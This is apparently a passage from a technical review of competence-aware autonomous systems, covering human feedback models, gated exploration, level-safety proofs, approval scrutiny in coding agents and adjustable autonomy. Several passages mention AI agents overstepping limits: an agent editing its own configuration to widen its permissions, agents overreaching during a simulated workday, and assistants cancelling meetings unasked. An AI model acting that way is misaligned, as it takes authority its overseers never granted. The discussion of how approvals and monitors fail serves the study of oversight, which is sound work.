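Keeping a separate count for every situation soon becomes impractical. In the navigation tests, the state at an intersection includes whether there are pedestrians, whether something blocks the view, and how many other vehicles there are, from zero to four. That makes 20 situations for each direction of approach. The car has five possible actions and two levels of autonomy at which people's responses are informative, so it would need 200 counts. Collecting 20 responses for each would take 4,000 attempts at a single intersection.

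Basich and colleagues instead train a classifier on recorded responses to predict how a person will respond, given features of the state, the action and the level of autonomy. In the 2022 version the classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It can estimate the chance of an override in a combination of circumstances that the car has never met, using responses from similar ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, propose a similar approach for software agents. They identify what influences people's permission decisions through a user study, and build those factors into a machine-learning model.

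The classifier may pool situations that a person would treat very differently. Suppose the driver never objected in the 95 times the car pulled out with a clear view, but took over in four of the five times it pulled out with a blocked view. If the classifier ignores visibility, it estimates an override rate of 5/102, or about 5%, in both cases. Separate counts give about 1% with a clear view and 71% with a blocked one. A planner that relied on the pooled estimate might let the car pull out unsupervised when a truck blocks its view.

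Designers can limit the pooling by hand. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues kept separate feedback data for each action, so refusing to let a robot open a door did not affect its estimates for crossing a road. The 2020 overtaking simulation had tighter limits. Letting the car edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not change its estimate for a vehicle at any other distance or for an empty road, though the car could still apply what it learned on one single-lane road to another. Even with these limits, it reached its competence in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 signals, partly because each overtaking attempt covered a larger share of the possible states than each of the delivery robot's trips across campus.

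Pooling evidence across too few situations makes people answer more requests than necessary, while pooling it across too many can cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to pool freely when errors would do little harm, and otherwise to require evidence from the exact situation.

### What two safety drivers responded to

People may also respond to things that the model leaves out. Basich and colleagues looked for signs of this in override data from a real self-driving prototype with two safety drivers. The car either drove itself under supervision or gave the driver full control, and the driver overrode it by braking or accelerating while it was driving itself. For each driver, the researchers correlated three types of override with 11 features in the car's model.

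The drivers differed considerably. One feature had a correlation of 0.27 with a certain type of override for the first driver and −0.20 for the second, so the first driver was more likely to intervene when it was present and the second was less likely. Another feature had almost no correlation with one type of override for the first driver (−0.06) but a moderate negative one for the second (−0.41). Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model suits everyone. A car that uses one set of estimates for all its drivers could make poor predictions for each of them.

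Most of the correlations were weak, with 42 of the 66 below 0.2 in size. Basich and colleagues write that none exceeds 0.4, but their table contains two that do, −0.410 and −0.549, both for the second driver and the same type of override. The error makes little difference, since even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that type of override.

They take the weak correlations as a sign that the drivers were responding to things outside the model. That is plausible, but correlations with individual features can also be weak because drivers respond to combinations of features. Suppose a driver takes over only when it is both raining and dark, and each happens independently 10% of the time. Overrides then have a correlation of only 0.3 with rain and 0.3 with darkness, although the two features together predict every override. A better test is whether a classifier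 that can combine features still fails to predict what people do.

### Finding the missing features

When the model lacks a feature that matters to people, their responses can look random. Suppose a robot's model records only whether a door is open or closed, and people approve half of its requests to open closed doors. If they approve every request for a light door and refuse every request for a heavy one, adding the door's weight to the state makes their responses predictable.

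In the overtaking example, the missing feature might be whether a car is waiting behind. Designers could reasonably leave it out because it doesn't affect whether overtaking succeeds. But a driver who is holding up a queue may feel pressure to take control even though their own car is waiting safely.

Including every available feature from the start would make planning much harder. The unused features in the navigation tests are whether there is a vehicle behind, to the left or to the right, whether the car has been waiting, whether it is day or night, and whether it is sunny, rainy or snowy. Together they would multiply the number of states by 96. Basich and colleagues instead add features only as the responses show a need for them, a method they call iterative state space refinement. Each round goes as follows:

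1. The system looks for states in which, for at least one action, no response has a high predicted probability. The designer chooses the cutoff, such as 90%.
2. It rules out states where the responses could look mixed by chance. If a person is 95% consistent, one approval and one refusal in two requests will happen about 10% of the time. Five of each in ten requests will happen less than once in 10,000 times, so a feature is probably missing.
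3. It picks one of the remaining states at random and divides all the recorded responses into a training set and a validation set.
4. It ranks the unused features, alone or in groups, by how well they would help to predict the responses in that state.
5. For each of the best candidates, it trains a new feedback profile that includes the candidate and tests it on the validation set.
6. If the best candidate improves the predictions by enough, the system adds it to the state, recalculates λ and τ from the responses it already has, and makes a new plan.

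In the fourth step, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* ranks features by their correlation with the responses. The later papers use a method that also avoids choosing features that duplicate each other. Considering groups of features matters because some features, like rain and darkness in the earlier example, are much more informative together.

The later papers use the Matthews correlation coefficient for the test in the fifth step. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a driver takes over 5% of the time, a classifier that always predicts "no override" is right 95% of the time, but the planner can't use it to tell when an override is likely.

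In the last step, the new profile had to score above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the old one in the 2021 paper, and above zero and at least 0.2 higher in the 2022 paper. A stricter standard excludes features that seem to matter only by chance, but it may also exclude a feature that matters in only a few states.

The 2021 paper tested the method on a simulated campus, where the robot's model initially included only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility, pedestrian traffic, the size of doors and whether they could be pushed open. To make the problem harder, the researchers gave doors in one building colours that corresponded exactly to their sizes. The robot still found the right features. It couldn't measure pedestrian traffic, but it added the time of day as a substitute. Its level-optimality, the share of states in which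 it acts at its competence, rose to nearly 100%. A robot that could not add features started at about 93%, hardly improved, and kept needing help at the same rate. The starting figure is high because most places on the campus had no obstacle.

The method can find only features that the system can observe and that vary in its data. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes a robot that never learned that visibility at crosswalks mattered, because it made the same trip every time and used only one crosswalk.

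Basich and colleagues also tried the method on a small physical robot that had to get past doors, some of which it could push open and others that had to be pulled. At first it took the shortest route and asked for help at a pull door. After it added door type to its model, it went through a push door first, but then tried a nearby pull door and was refused. It did not yet have enough evidence to tell whether people objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. Its final route was longer but used only push doors.

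### Cautious, conscientious and rushed drivers

The 2022 paper tested refinement with simulated drivers who had different habits. In the overtaking task there were three:

- The cautious driver takes over when it is snowing, or when it is both raining and dark.
- The conscientious driver takes over if the car waits too long while another vehicle is behind it.
- The rushed driver takes over if the car waits too long, or if it fails to go when it has priority.

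With each of them, the car reached 100% or nearly 100% level-optimality in the states it visited after fewer than 50 signals. Its level-optimality over all states, visited or not, was also higher than without refinement. In the navigation task, which used versions of the cautious and conscientious drivers, the car reached 100% in the states it visited and needed far fewer signals than a car without refinement. It added only features that the simulated drivers used.

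A perfect score can mean that the car gives up control when it could have managed alone, as with the distrustful person in the earlier example. The weather has no effect on the simulated car's abilities, and the conscientious driver sometimes takes over when the car is right to wait. Real drivers are also less consistent than these rules, and the tests do not show how many signals the method would need with real people.

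### When the signals stop

In the overtaking tests, the cars without refinement often switched back to manual control. This was right in some conditions, such as when another vehicle was waiting behind, but wrong in others that the car could not tell apart from them. After switching, the car received no further feedback that could correct its mistake, because a driver who is already in control has nothing to approve or override.

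Bad luck can have the same effect even when no feature is missing. Suppose overtaking takes four steps. Under supervision, each step costs 2 + 10v, where v is the override rate, so overtaking costs 8 + 40v. Under manual control, the driver does everything for a single human cost of 10, and the total is 14. Supervision is therefore better if the override rate is below 15%. If the true rate is 5%, supervision costs 10 and is clearly the better choice.

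Suppose that many identical cars each make 20 supervised steps before they choose. About one in 13 will record three or more overrides by chance. Three overrides give an estimate of 4/22, or 18%, which makes supervision appear to cost 15.3. Those cars switch to manual control, where they record no more overrides, and each manoeuvre continues to cost 4 more than necessary.

A car that underestimates the override rate will usually correct its estimate, because it keeps driving under supervision and the driver keeps taking over. If it overestimates the rate, it may stop driving under supervision and so never collect the data that would correct the error. The proof that the estimates converge on the true probabilities assumes that the system keeps trying every action in every state, and a plan that always chooses the level with the lowest estimated cost can break this assumption.

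The car can correct this by occasionally trying supervision again, even though its current estimate favours manual control. For the unlucky car, one more supervised manoeuvre has an estimated cost only 1.3 higher than manual control. If the estimate is wrong, correcting it lowers the cost of every later manoeuvre by 4, so trying again is well worthwhile if the car will overtake many more times.

A system that operates without supervision can also stop receiving the human feedback it learns from. In the 2020 overtaking simulation by Basich and colleagues, the car learned to complete the whole manoeuvre alone and then received no further information from the human. Its level-optimality stopped rising at about 90% because it had rarely or never visited the remaining states. Such a car would also have no overrides to learn from if road conditions changed.

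### Approval without scrutiny

A person who approves requests without reading them causes the opposite error. The system records a long run of approvals, and its estimate of the refusal rate falls towards zero. If its own model leaves out a danger, such as the black ice in the earlier example, the action then looks safe. More data does not help, because it only improves the prediction that this person will say yes and does not show that the action is harmless. Supervision has the same weakness, because a satisfied driver and a sleeping one both give no feedback.

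According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take an individual action, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People may read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with, and someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach. Whatever the reason, a feedback profile that pooled both kinds of request would predict responses to either kind poorly.

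A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. As Anthropic notes, most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of those that the person catches, and f the share of all requests that the person refuses although they are harmless. Then

**refusal rate = pc + f**

A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of requests are dangerous and the person refuses all of them. It could also mean that 22% are dangerous and the person refuses about one in seven of those, or that hardly any are dangerous and the person refuses for other reasons. The system observes only the overall refusal rate, so it can't tell these cases apart.

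To measure c, a study must include requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company produced these figures itself and published them to support a decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. Engineers might be more careful with a live database. Still, the study measures whether people notice a dangerous request, which an approval rate cannot do, and a catch rate of one in seven is low.

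Such low rates can make asking worse than useless. In the earlier example of one risky step, with a 5% chance of a failure that costs 100, acting alone costs 6. If an approver catches a share c of the failures and nobody watches afterwards, asking for approval costs

3 + 0.05 × [14c + 100(1 − c)] = 8 − 4.3c

With a perfect approver, the total is 3.7, as before. At c = 0.136 it is 7.4, so the person spends time on the request and the total is still higher than if the system had acted alone. Approval is worth requesting only if the person catches more than about 47% of failures. A planner that assumes a perfect approver will ask far too often, and if scrutiny declines with the number of prompts, every unnecessary request also makes later answers less reliable.

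Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of the coding agent automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

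Experienced users may move from approving actions in advance to supervising, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But they may also give it harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, or have firmer ideas about how they want the work done. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. So we can't infer from the increase that the agent became less reliable, or from a low rate among new users that it made few errors. The figures are more useful for estimating how much work people do and which level of autonomy they choose.

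To estimate the error rate, someone has to check the work independently of the original approvals. For example, a reviewer could carefully examine a random sample of 200 approved commands. If four are harmful, the counting formula gives an error rate of 5/202, or about 2.5%, among approved commands. That figure depends on the reviewer's care rather than the original users'.

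## Gaining autonomy by permission

A system learns how people respond at a level of autonomy only by using that level. If a car has never overtaken without supervision, it has no record of how that goes, and trying it could cause a crash. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, usually fill such gaps through exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't currently look best. Basich and colleagues restrict this with **gated exploration**, in which the system needs a person's permission before it tries a level that its autonomy profile forbids.

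### How the system asks for a new level

In an example from the 2022 paper, a car is at first allowed to overtake only under manual control, with prior approval or under supervision. It learns that the driver rarely overrides it in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic. Unsupervised operation now has the lowest expected cost in those conditions, so the car asks the driver to permit it.

For a given state and action, the procedure has five steps:

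1. The system lists the levels its profile permits and their neighbours. Two levels are neighbours if no other level lies between them.
2. It estimates the expected total cost q of taking the action at each of these levels.
3. It draws one level at random, with cheaper levels more likely.
4. If the profile already permits that level, nothing changes.
5. Otherwise it asks the human. After a yes, it adds the level to the profile for that state and action. After a no, it leaves the profile alone.

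The draw in the third step uses a softmax, which turns costs into probabilities:

**P(l) = exp(−q(l)) / Σ exp(−q(l′))**, with the sum over all the listed levels

For a step that never fails, with the costs used earlier (11 for manual control, 3 for approval, 2 for supervision and 1 for acting alone), the system draws unsupervised operation 67% of the time, supervision 24%, approval 9% and manual control almost never. These figures depend on the units in which costs are measured, so the designer's choice of units also determines how much the system explores. With units a tenth as large, every cost is ten times higher and the system draws unsupervised operation more than 99.99% of the time.

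In their 2022 tests, Basich and colleagues reduced this effect by giving each level a "potential" between 0 and 1. A level's potential drops to 0 when the system draws that level and otherwise rises at each draw by the level's probability in the formula above. The system then applies the softmax to the potentials instead of the costs. With three levels, each has at least a 15% chance at each draw, however high its estimated cost.

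When a human approves a new level of autonomy, the approval covers every later use of that level in the same state, not just a single action. One approval can therefore save hundreds of requests, but if it is mistaken, it can also lead to hundreds of unsupervised errors.

### How strict the starting profile should be

A designer could write a profile that permits exactly one level of autonomy for each state and action. Planning is then easy, because only the action is left to choose, but the profile may permanently rule out the best plan. A profile that permits every level includes the best plan, but it takes longer to search and lets the system act alone where it shouldn't. Basich and colleagues recommend a profile that is strict where a failure would be serious and looser elsewhere. A car's profile might be strict around pedestrians and at large intersections, and looser on highways if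 testing has shown the risk to be low.

The earlier example shows roughly how sure a designer should be that a step is safe before letting the car act alone. Suppose the step either never fails or fails 5% of the time at a cost of 100, and the designer doesn't know which. Acting alone costs 1 if the step is safe and 6 on average if it isn't. Supervision by a perfect human costs 2 if the step is safe and 2.5 if it isn't. Letting the car act alone from the start has the lower expected cost only if the designer is more than 78% sure that the step is safe. If a failure costs 1,000, the threshold is 98%. If a failure costs 10, acting alone costs less whether or not the step is safe, so there is no reason to forbid it.

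The case for a strict start is probably stronger than these figures suggest. A car that begins under supervision collects the evidence it needs to request more autonomy, whereas one that begins unsupervised may collect no overrides. Gated exploration also only adds levels, so it can loosen a profile but not tighten it.

The right restriction also depends on what help is possible at that moment. In the 2020 overtaking simulation, the car could start only with manual control or approval while it was behind the obstacle. In the oncoming lane, it could not stop and wait for an answer, so Basich and colleagues permitted manual control and supervision there instead.

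*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar starting profile for coding agents working on scientific workflows. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the home directory, and before it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. One reason for the rule about other files is that they include the agent's own configuration, which it could otherwise edit to change its permissions and avoid having to ask.

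### What the safety result guarantees

Basich and colleagues call a system **level-safe** if its profile contains no level that the human would never allow. In symbols,

**κ(s, a) ⊆ κ_H(s, a)** for every state and action

where κ_H(s, a) is the set of levels that the human will allow with nonzero probability. They prove that a system that starts level-safe, and widens its profile only by gated exploration, stays level-safe. The proof is short. The system adds a level only after a yes, and a human who has said yes to a level evidently had a nonzero probability of allowing it.

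The word "nonzero" makes this a weak guarantee. Suppose a driver thinks unsupervised overtaking is a bad idea but says yes by mistake 2% of the time. Unsupervised overtaking then belongs to κ_H, so the car is level-safe even after it acts on a mistaken yes. The definition doesn't limit how often the car may ask, and over 50 requests the chance of at least one mistaken yes is 64%. Requiring two yeses in a row would cut the risk to about 2%, if the mistakes are independent. A waiting period after each refusal would also help.

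The guarantee also covers only what the person was asked about. If the system applies a yes to similar states, it may permit a level of autonomy in a state where the person would have refused it, so the researchers limited such generalisation in the 2020 overtaking simulation. Coding agents have the same problem with standing permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line coding tool had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit an interpreter such as Python, so a user who meant to permit a few test scripts has in practice permitted almost any command.

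Telling people what a request would lead to helps them judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved 55% of unsafe requests made with a conventional prompt, but only 24% when the prompt set out the consequences. Approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from the added information. When two prompts contained the same facts, the one organised around consequences did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment covered only single actions. This information matters even more in a request for a new level of autonomy, because the person has to imagine every situation the level will cover.

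*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three arrangements in a simulated day of an assistant's work: people approving every action, a model reviewing every action, and people writing four standing rules beforehand. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

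*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when people approve an agent's actions without checking them, the agent has more autonomy than the level configured in its profile. The paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit proposals. It also recommends testing reviewers with incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm.

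A system could make fewer requests by predicting the person's answer, but it would then be acting without permission. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a model that predicted people's decisions about data access was right 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high. Each time such a model wrongly predicts a yes, the system does something the person would have refused. The proof of level-safety does not apply to a system that acts on these predictions.

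### When the system reaches the right levels

A level-safe system could stay under manual control forever, so Basich and colleagues also prove a convergence result. They consider a system that uses gated exploration until more feedback would have almost no value, and from then on always chooses the permitted level with the lowest estimated cost. In the long run, such a system becomes level-optimal, meaning that it acts at its competence in every state. The result needs these conditions:

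- There is one human, whose response probabilities never change and depend only on the current state, the action and the levels of autonomy.
- The system keeps receiving responses for every state-action pair, without limit.
- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the starting profile to the best level, and the human would permit every level in the chain.

Basich and colleagues also assume that the human is fairly consistent, which the 2022 paper defines as giving the appropriate response with at least some fixed probability. The convergence proof doesn't use this assumption. If a driver overrides at random half the time, the system's estimate of the override probability converges to one half, and the system learns the level of autonomy that has the lowest cost with that driver, according to the domain model. Consistency matters for how fast the system learns and for finding missing features.

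The third condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a car's levels of autonomy run from manual control through approval and supervision to unsupervised operation, and it starts with manual control only. The driver is willing to supervise overtaking but refuses to approve every small movement in advance. The car can't propose supervision until it has permission to use the approval level, so it stays under manual control. Leaving out the approval level, as the researchers did in their 2022 overtaking tests, solves the problem by putting supervision directly after manual control.

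The proof of convergence relies on the car continuing to ask for permission, which also creates a safety risk. If the human permits the best level only 2% of the times the car proposes it, the car needs 50 requests on average to get permission. Repeated requests also make it likely that the human will eventually say yes by mistake, even if the chance of a mistake on any single request is small.

Response probabilities change in practice. Wu and colleagues found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made mistakes. Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to stabilize once they know the system, provided its abilities stay the same. They suggest an initial training period and agreed criteria for feedback. Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, adds that if many cars in a fleet pool their data, the responses come from drivers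 with different habits, and no single set of probabilities describes them all.

### Checking the proof

The proof has to show that more feedback eventually stops being useful. It measures usefulness by the **expected value of sample information** (EVSI), the expected saving from seeing one more response before choosing a level. If q(l) is the cost of level l, which is uncertain because the response probabilities are, then

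EVSI = min over l of E[q(l)] − Σ Pr(σ) × min over l of E[q(l) | σ], with the sum over all responses σ

The first term is the expected cost of choosing now. The second is the average cost of choosing after the response.

Both the 2020 and the 2022 papers use a different formula. Once the system knows the true response probabilities, it reduces to

Σ max over l of [ U(l) × λ(σ | l) ] − max over l of U(l)

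where U(l) is the value of level l and λ(σ | l) is the probability of response σ at that level. The papers define U as an expected cost, so the maximum should be a minimum, but that is easy to repair. The larger problem is that the maximum is inside the sum and the probabilities depend on the level. The formula can therefore use one level for one response and another level for the next, as if the system could receive responses at several levels at once.

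The result can be nonzero even when the true value is 0. Suppose the system knows the response probabilities exactly and can choose only between approval, which costs 3.7, and supervision, which costs 2.5. Approval produces a yes or a no, while supervision produces an override or no feedback, so the two levels share no responses. The sum is then 3.7 + 2.5 = 6.2, and subtracting the maximum of 3.7 leaves 2.5. Using negative costs as values also gives 2.5. But the true value is 0 because the system has nothing to learn.

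The published derivation reaches 0, but only by moving the maximum outside the sum, which is not valid in general. One of its intermediate lines is wrong even with a single level. With two possible responses, that line equals U, but the lines before and after it equal 0.

The conclusion is still right, and a simpler argument proves it. If the system is certain of the response probabilities, Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged after any response that can occur. The estimated costs therefore stay the same, and so does the level with the lowest estimated cost. This makes the two terms of the correct formula equal, so the EVSI is 0.

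The system approaches certainty but never reaches it, so the proof also has to cover beliefs that are almost certain. One response can't be worth more than learning the exact probabilities, and the value of learning them shrinks to zero as the belief narrows, provided that expected costs are finite and vary continuously with the probabilities. Manual control that always completes the task keeps the costs finite.

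The stopping rule has a more serious problem, because one response can have no value even when several together would. The unlucky car switched to manual control because its estimate of the override rate, 4/22 or 18%, was above the 15% limit for supervision. One more step without an override would lower the estimate only to 4/23, or 17%, and another override would raise it, so neither would change the choice. The EVSI of a single response is therefore exactly 0, and by this measure the car has nothing left to learn about that choice. Yet five more steps without an override would bring the estimate below 15%, and by the car's own estimate the chance of that is 40%.

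Economists have known of this effect since Radner and Stiglitz's work in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that information that barely moves a belief is worthless if the same action remains best. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell show that when a fixed number of measurements must be divided among identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some alternatives than to measure all of them equally, because a few measurements of each may not change any decision. A system that uses gated exploration should therefore calculate the value of a batch of responses, perhaps 20, before it decides to stop.

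### Why a settled plan stops learning

The convergence result requires unlimited responses for every state-action pair, but it also requires the system to stop exploring and follow its best plan. These requirements conflict because a system that follows a settled plan can stop receiving feedback, as in the earlier overtaking examples, or stop visiting some states entirely. For example, a delivery robot that has settled on a detour no longer visits the crosswalk it avoids.

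A standard remedy is to explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, the system could try another permitted level with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, which gives about seven or eight trials in the first 1,000 visits. The number of trials grows without limit, but their share of visits falls to zero, so they add very little to the average cost.

This doesn't help with states that the plan avoids. To learn about the crosswalk, the robot needs either errands that make the crosswalk worth using or a designer willing to send it there occasionally, even when another route is better.

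### What the simulations found

In their 2020 campus simulation, Basich and colleagues compared giving a robot a fixed errand with giving it varied ones. The robot had to cross streets with no, light or heavy traffic and go through doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. Its starting profile allowed only manual control and approval at these obstacles. Each result is an average of ten runs.

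On the fixed errand, the robot asked for approval for 46% of its actions on the first trip and had stopped asking by the 100th. By the 150th, it was close to 100% level-optimal in the states its plan could reach, but only about 90% over all states. With random errands, it was about 95% level-optimal over all states after 150 trips and nearly 100% after 450.

The 2022 navigation tests used a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. On one fixed route, Basich and colleagues compared the competence-aware car with a car that always drove under supervision and ignored the cost of human help. After fewer than 40 signals, the competence-aware car had a much lower average cost. On random routes, it became level-optimal in all reachable states with each of the four simulated people described earlier, including the one whose consistency stayed at 80%. The car learned to avoid the busy downtown and the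 university campus, where it would have needed more help.

| Simulation | Signals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Campus robot, fixed errand (2020) | About 275 | Nearly 100% level-optimal in reachable states |
| Campus robot, random errands (2020) | About 375 | Nearly 100% level-optimal |
| Overtaking (2020) | Fewer than 60 | Almost 90% level-optimal |
| Navigation, fixed route (2022) | Fewer than 40 | Much lower cost than constant supervision |
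| Overtaking (2022) | Slightly more than 100 | 100% level-optimal in reachable states |

The comparison with constant supervision shows that learning is worthwhile, but constant supervision is a weak baseline because a car that always drives under it is overridden at the same rate however long it drives. A fixed rule such as "act alone on clear roads and hand over at busy intersections" would have been a stronger baseline.

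In the 2022 tests, the program decided requests for a new level automatically, without input from a real or simulated person. It granted the highest level if the probability of an override was below 15% for navigation or 5% for overtaking. The starting profile already included every other level, so the car never had to move up through several levels.

The stricter limit helps explain why overtaking needed more signals. Under the counting formula from earlier, the estimated chance of an override falls below 15% after five attempts without one, but takes 19 to fall below 5%. The tests used a random forest, so the actual numbers would differ. Five attempts are weak evidence, because a driver who would override 20% of the time still lets five in a row pass about a third of the time.

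A strict limit can also keep a good car under supervision permanently. When the simulated people are inconsistent, they pick a response at random, so someone who is 80% consistent needlessly overrides the car 10% of the time. That rate is below the limit for navigation but above the limit for overtaking, so with that driver, even a car that never made a mistake would not be allowed to overtake alone.

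### Real robots and software agents

Basich reported in 2020 that an initial version of the approach had run on a working self-driving prototype, but gave no measurements. The 2022 paper adds that internal tests on a prototype showed how hard it is to specify the model fully, which led to the method for finding missing features.

*ARMADA* (2025) describes a later system in which real robots detect their own failures, ask a human for help and learn from it. After two rounds of further training, the rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method called Sirius. These robots needed less help because they became better at the task, whereas a competence-aware system can need less help without improving its skills, by learning where people don't object.

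*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a scheme for language-model agents that is much like gated exploration. An agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, from drafts that a person reviews in full to independent work. To move up a level, the agent needs a recorded authorization from a person, and its rate of human corrections must be low and must have fallen since three review periods earlier. If a quality scorer is available, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass. As written, the rule never promotes an agent that was flawless from the start, because a correction rate of zero can't fall.

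Their scheme also moves an agent down automatically if corrections become too frequent, which gated exploration cannot do. In their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, another model judged the quality of the outputs. The pilot didn't test whether promotions went to the right skills. Neither the pilot nor the other work on language-model agents described here measures whether an agent that asks for one level at a time reaches the right level with real people.

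### When the system changes after it gets permission

A new sensor or a software update can make old permissions unsafe, because the person gave them to a system that behaved differently. Basich suggests moving the system to a lower level in every state the change affects, so it has to regain the higher level. This keeps permissions and feedback for the unaffected states, but someone has to identify the affected ones. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, instead limits autonomy according to how the robot learns. A robot that keeps learning on site can't have the highest levels, and if it stops meeting the conditions of a permission, it drops one level without waiting for a human decision.

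*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests letting learned preferences fade over time, unlike a permanent "always allow". Permissions the user granted by mistake would eventually lapse, but the agent would also have to ask again about permissions that were right.

Language-model agents can change in the middle of a job by storing new instructions in memory, adding a tool or handing work to another agent. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the user's permission therefore limits in advance the effects the agent may ever have, for example to editing files in one project, and lists the changes the agent can undergo without losing that permission. If the agent changes in any other way, an external monitor suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be harmless.

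The agent can gain authority up to the ceiling through good performance. No test result or record of success can raise the ceiling, because the agent may have produced that evidence itself, so raising it requires a new permission from the user. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within what users have permitted, provided that the monitor checks every protected action, correctly identifies its possible effects and is beyond the agent's control.

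Their guarantee is stronger than level-safety in one respect. Level-safety limits the agent to whatever the human might approve, so one careless approval can widen the profile. A ceiling fixed in advance changes only if the human approves a request for a new ceiling. Their result is purely theoretical, and it doesn't show that the user chose a sensible ceiling or that the agent's permitted actions serve the user's purpose.

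## Answers that come late or not at all

In a competence-aware system, a person approves or rejects each request. In an office, that person may not answer because they are in a meeting or away from their phone. The system then has to decide how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a method for this, developed after a simpler rule had failed in daily use.

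### The five-minute rule

Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. Friday could reach its user through a dialog box on their workstation or through a mobile device. It handled four decisions: whether the user would get to a meeting on time, whether to volunteer them for a presentation, when to close the auction that chose the presenter, and what to order for lunch.

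The decision about meetings was the most frequent and the hardest. If Friday asked and the user didn't answer, colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room, but if it guessed, it might cancel a meeting the user was on their way to.

The first version learned from examples when to ask and when to decide alone. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, so the researchers added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This worked better, but when the assistants began to run around the clock, there were some dramatic failures:

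- When the time limit ran out, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Another volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give.
- The assistant that volunteered its user also wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- One assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

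The time limit prevented endless waiting, but it also forced Friday to decide when it knew too little to decide well.

### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rule with a **transfer-of-control strategy**, a planned sequence of steps in which the agent can hand over a decision, take it back, or change commitments to other people to gain time. They write the five-minute rule as H(5)A, meaning that the human has control for up to five minutes and then the agent decides. Under a longer strategy, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting, ask again, and only then decide for itself.

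To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each. For a strategy that asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, it is

**EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]**

P(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and W(t) is the total cost of waiting until then. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's decision and the agent's, including the cost of possible mistakes. The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where none does. For simplicity, this version keeps Q_H and Q_A constant, although the original lets them change as people learn more.

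The best time to take a decision back follows from comparing one more minute of waiting with acting now. The agent should keep waiting as long as

(chance of an answer per minute) × (Q_H − Q_A) > cost of waiting per minute

Suppose the human's decision is worth 30 more than the agent's, and the chance of an answer stays at 0.1 per minute until the person replies. Each minute of waiting then adds 3 on average. If it also reduces the total by a constant 2, the agent should keep waiting, however long it has already waited, because past losses can't be recovered and the next minute has the same expected gain as the first. The answer takes 10 minutes on average, so the expected loss from waiting is 20, which leaves a net gain of 10 over deciding immediately. With a five-minute limit, the net gain would be only 3.9.

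If the cost per minute instead rises as 0.2t, it reaches 3 after 15 minutes, and the agent should take the decision back then. There is a 78% chance that the person answers first. The best limit depends heavily on how much better the human's decision is:

| Human's advantage | Best time limit | Gain with best limit | Gain with five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 0.2 | −0.6 |
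| 30 | 15 minutes | 14.5 | 10 |
| 300 | 150 minutes | 280 | 116 |

No single limit suits all three cases. A five-minute wait is worse than not asking when the human's advantage is small, and far too short when it is large. Scerri and colleagues identify the same problem with the old rule, which did well when Friday's decision was about as good as the user's and badly when the user's was ten times better.

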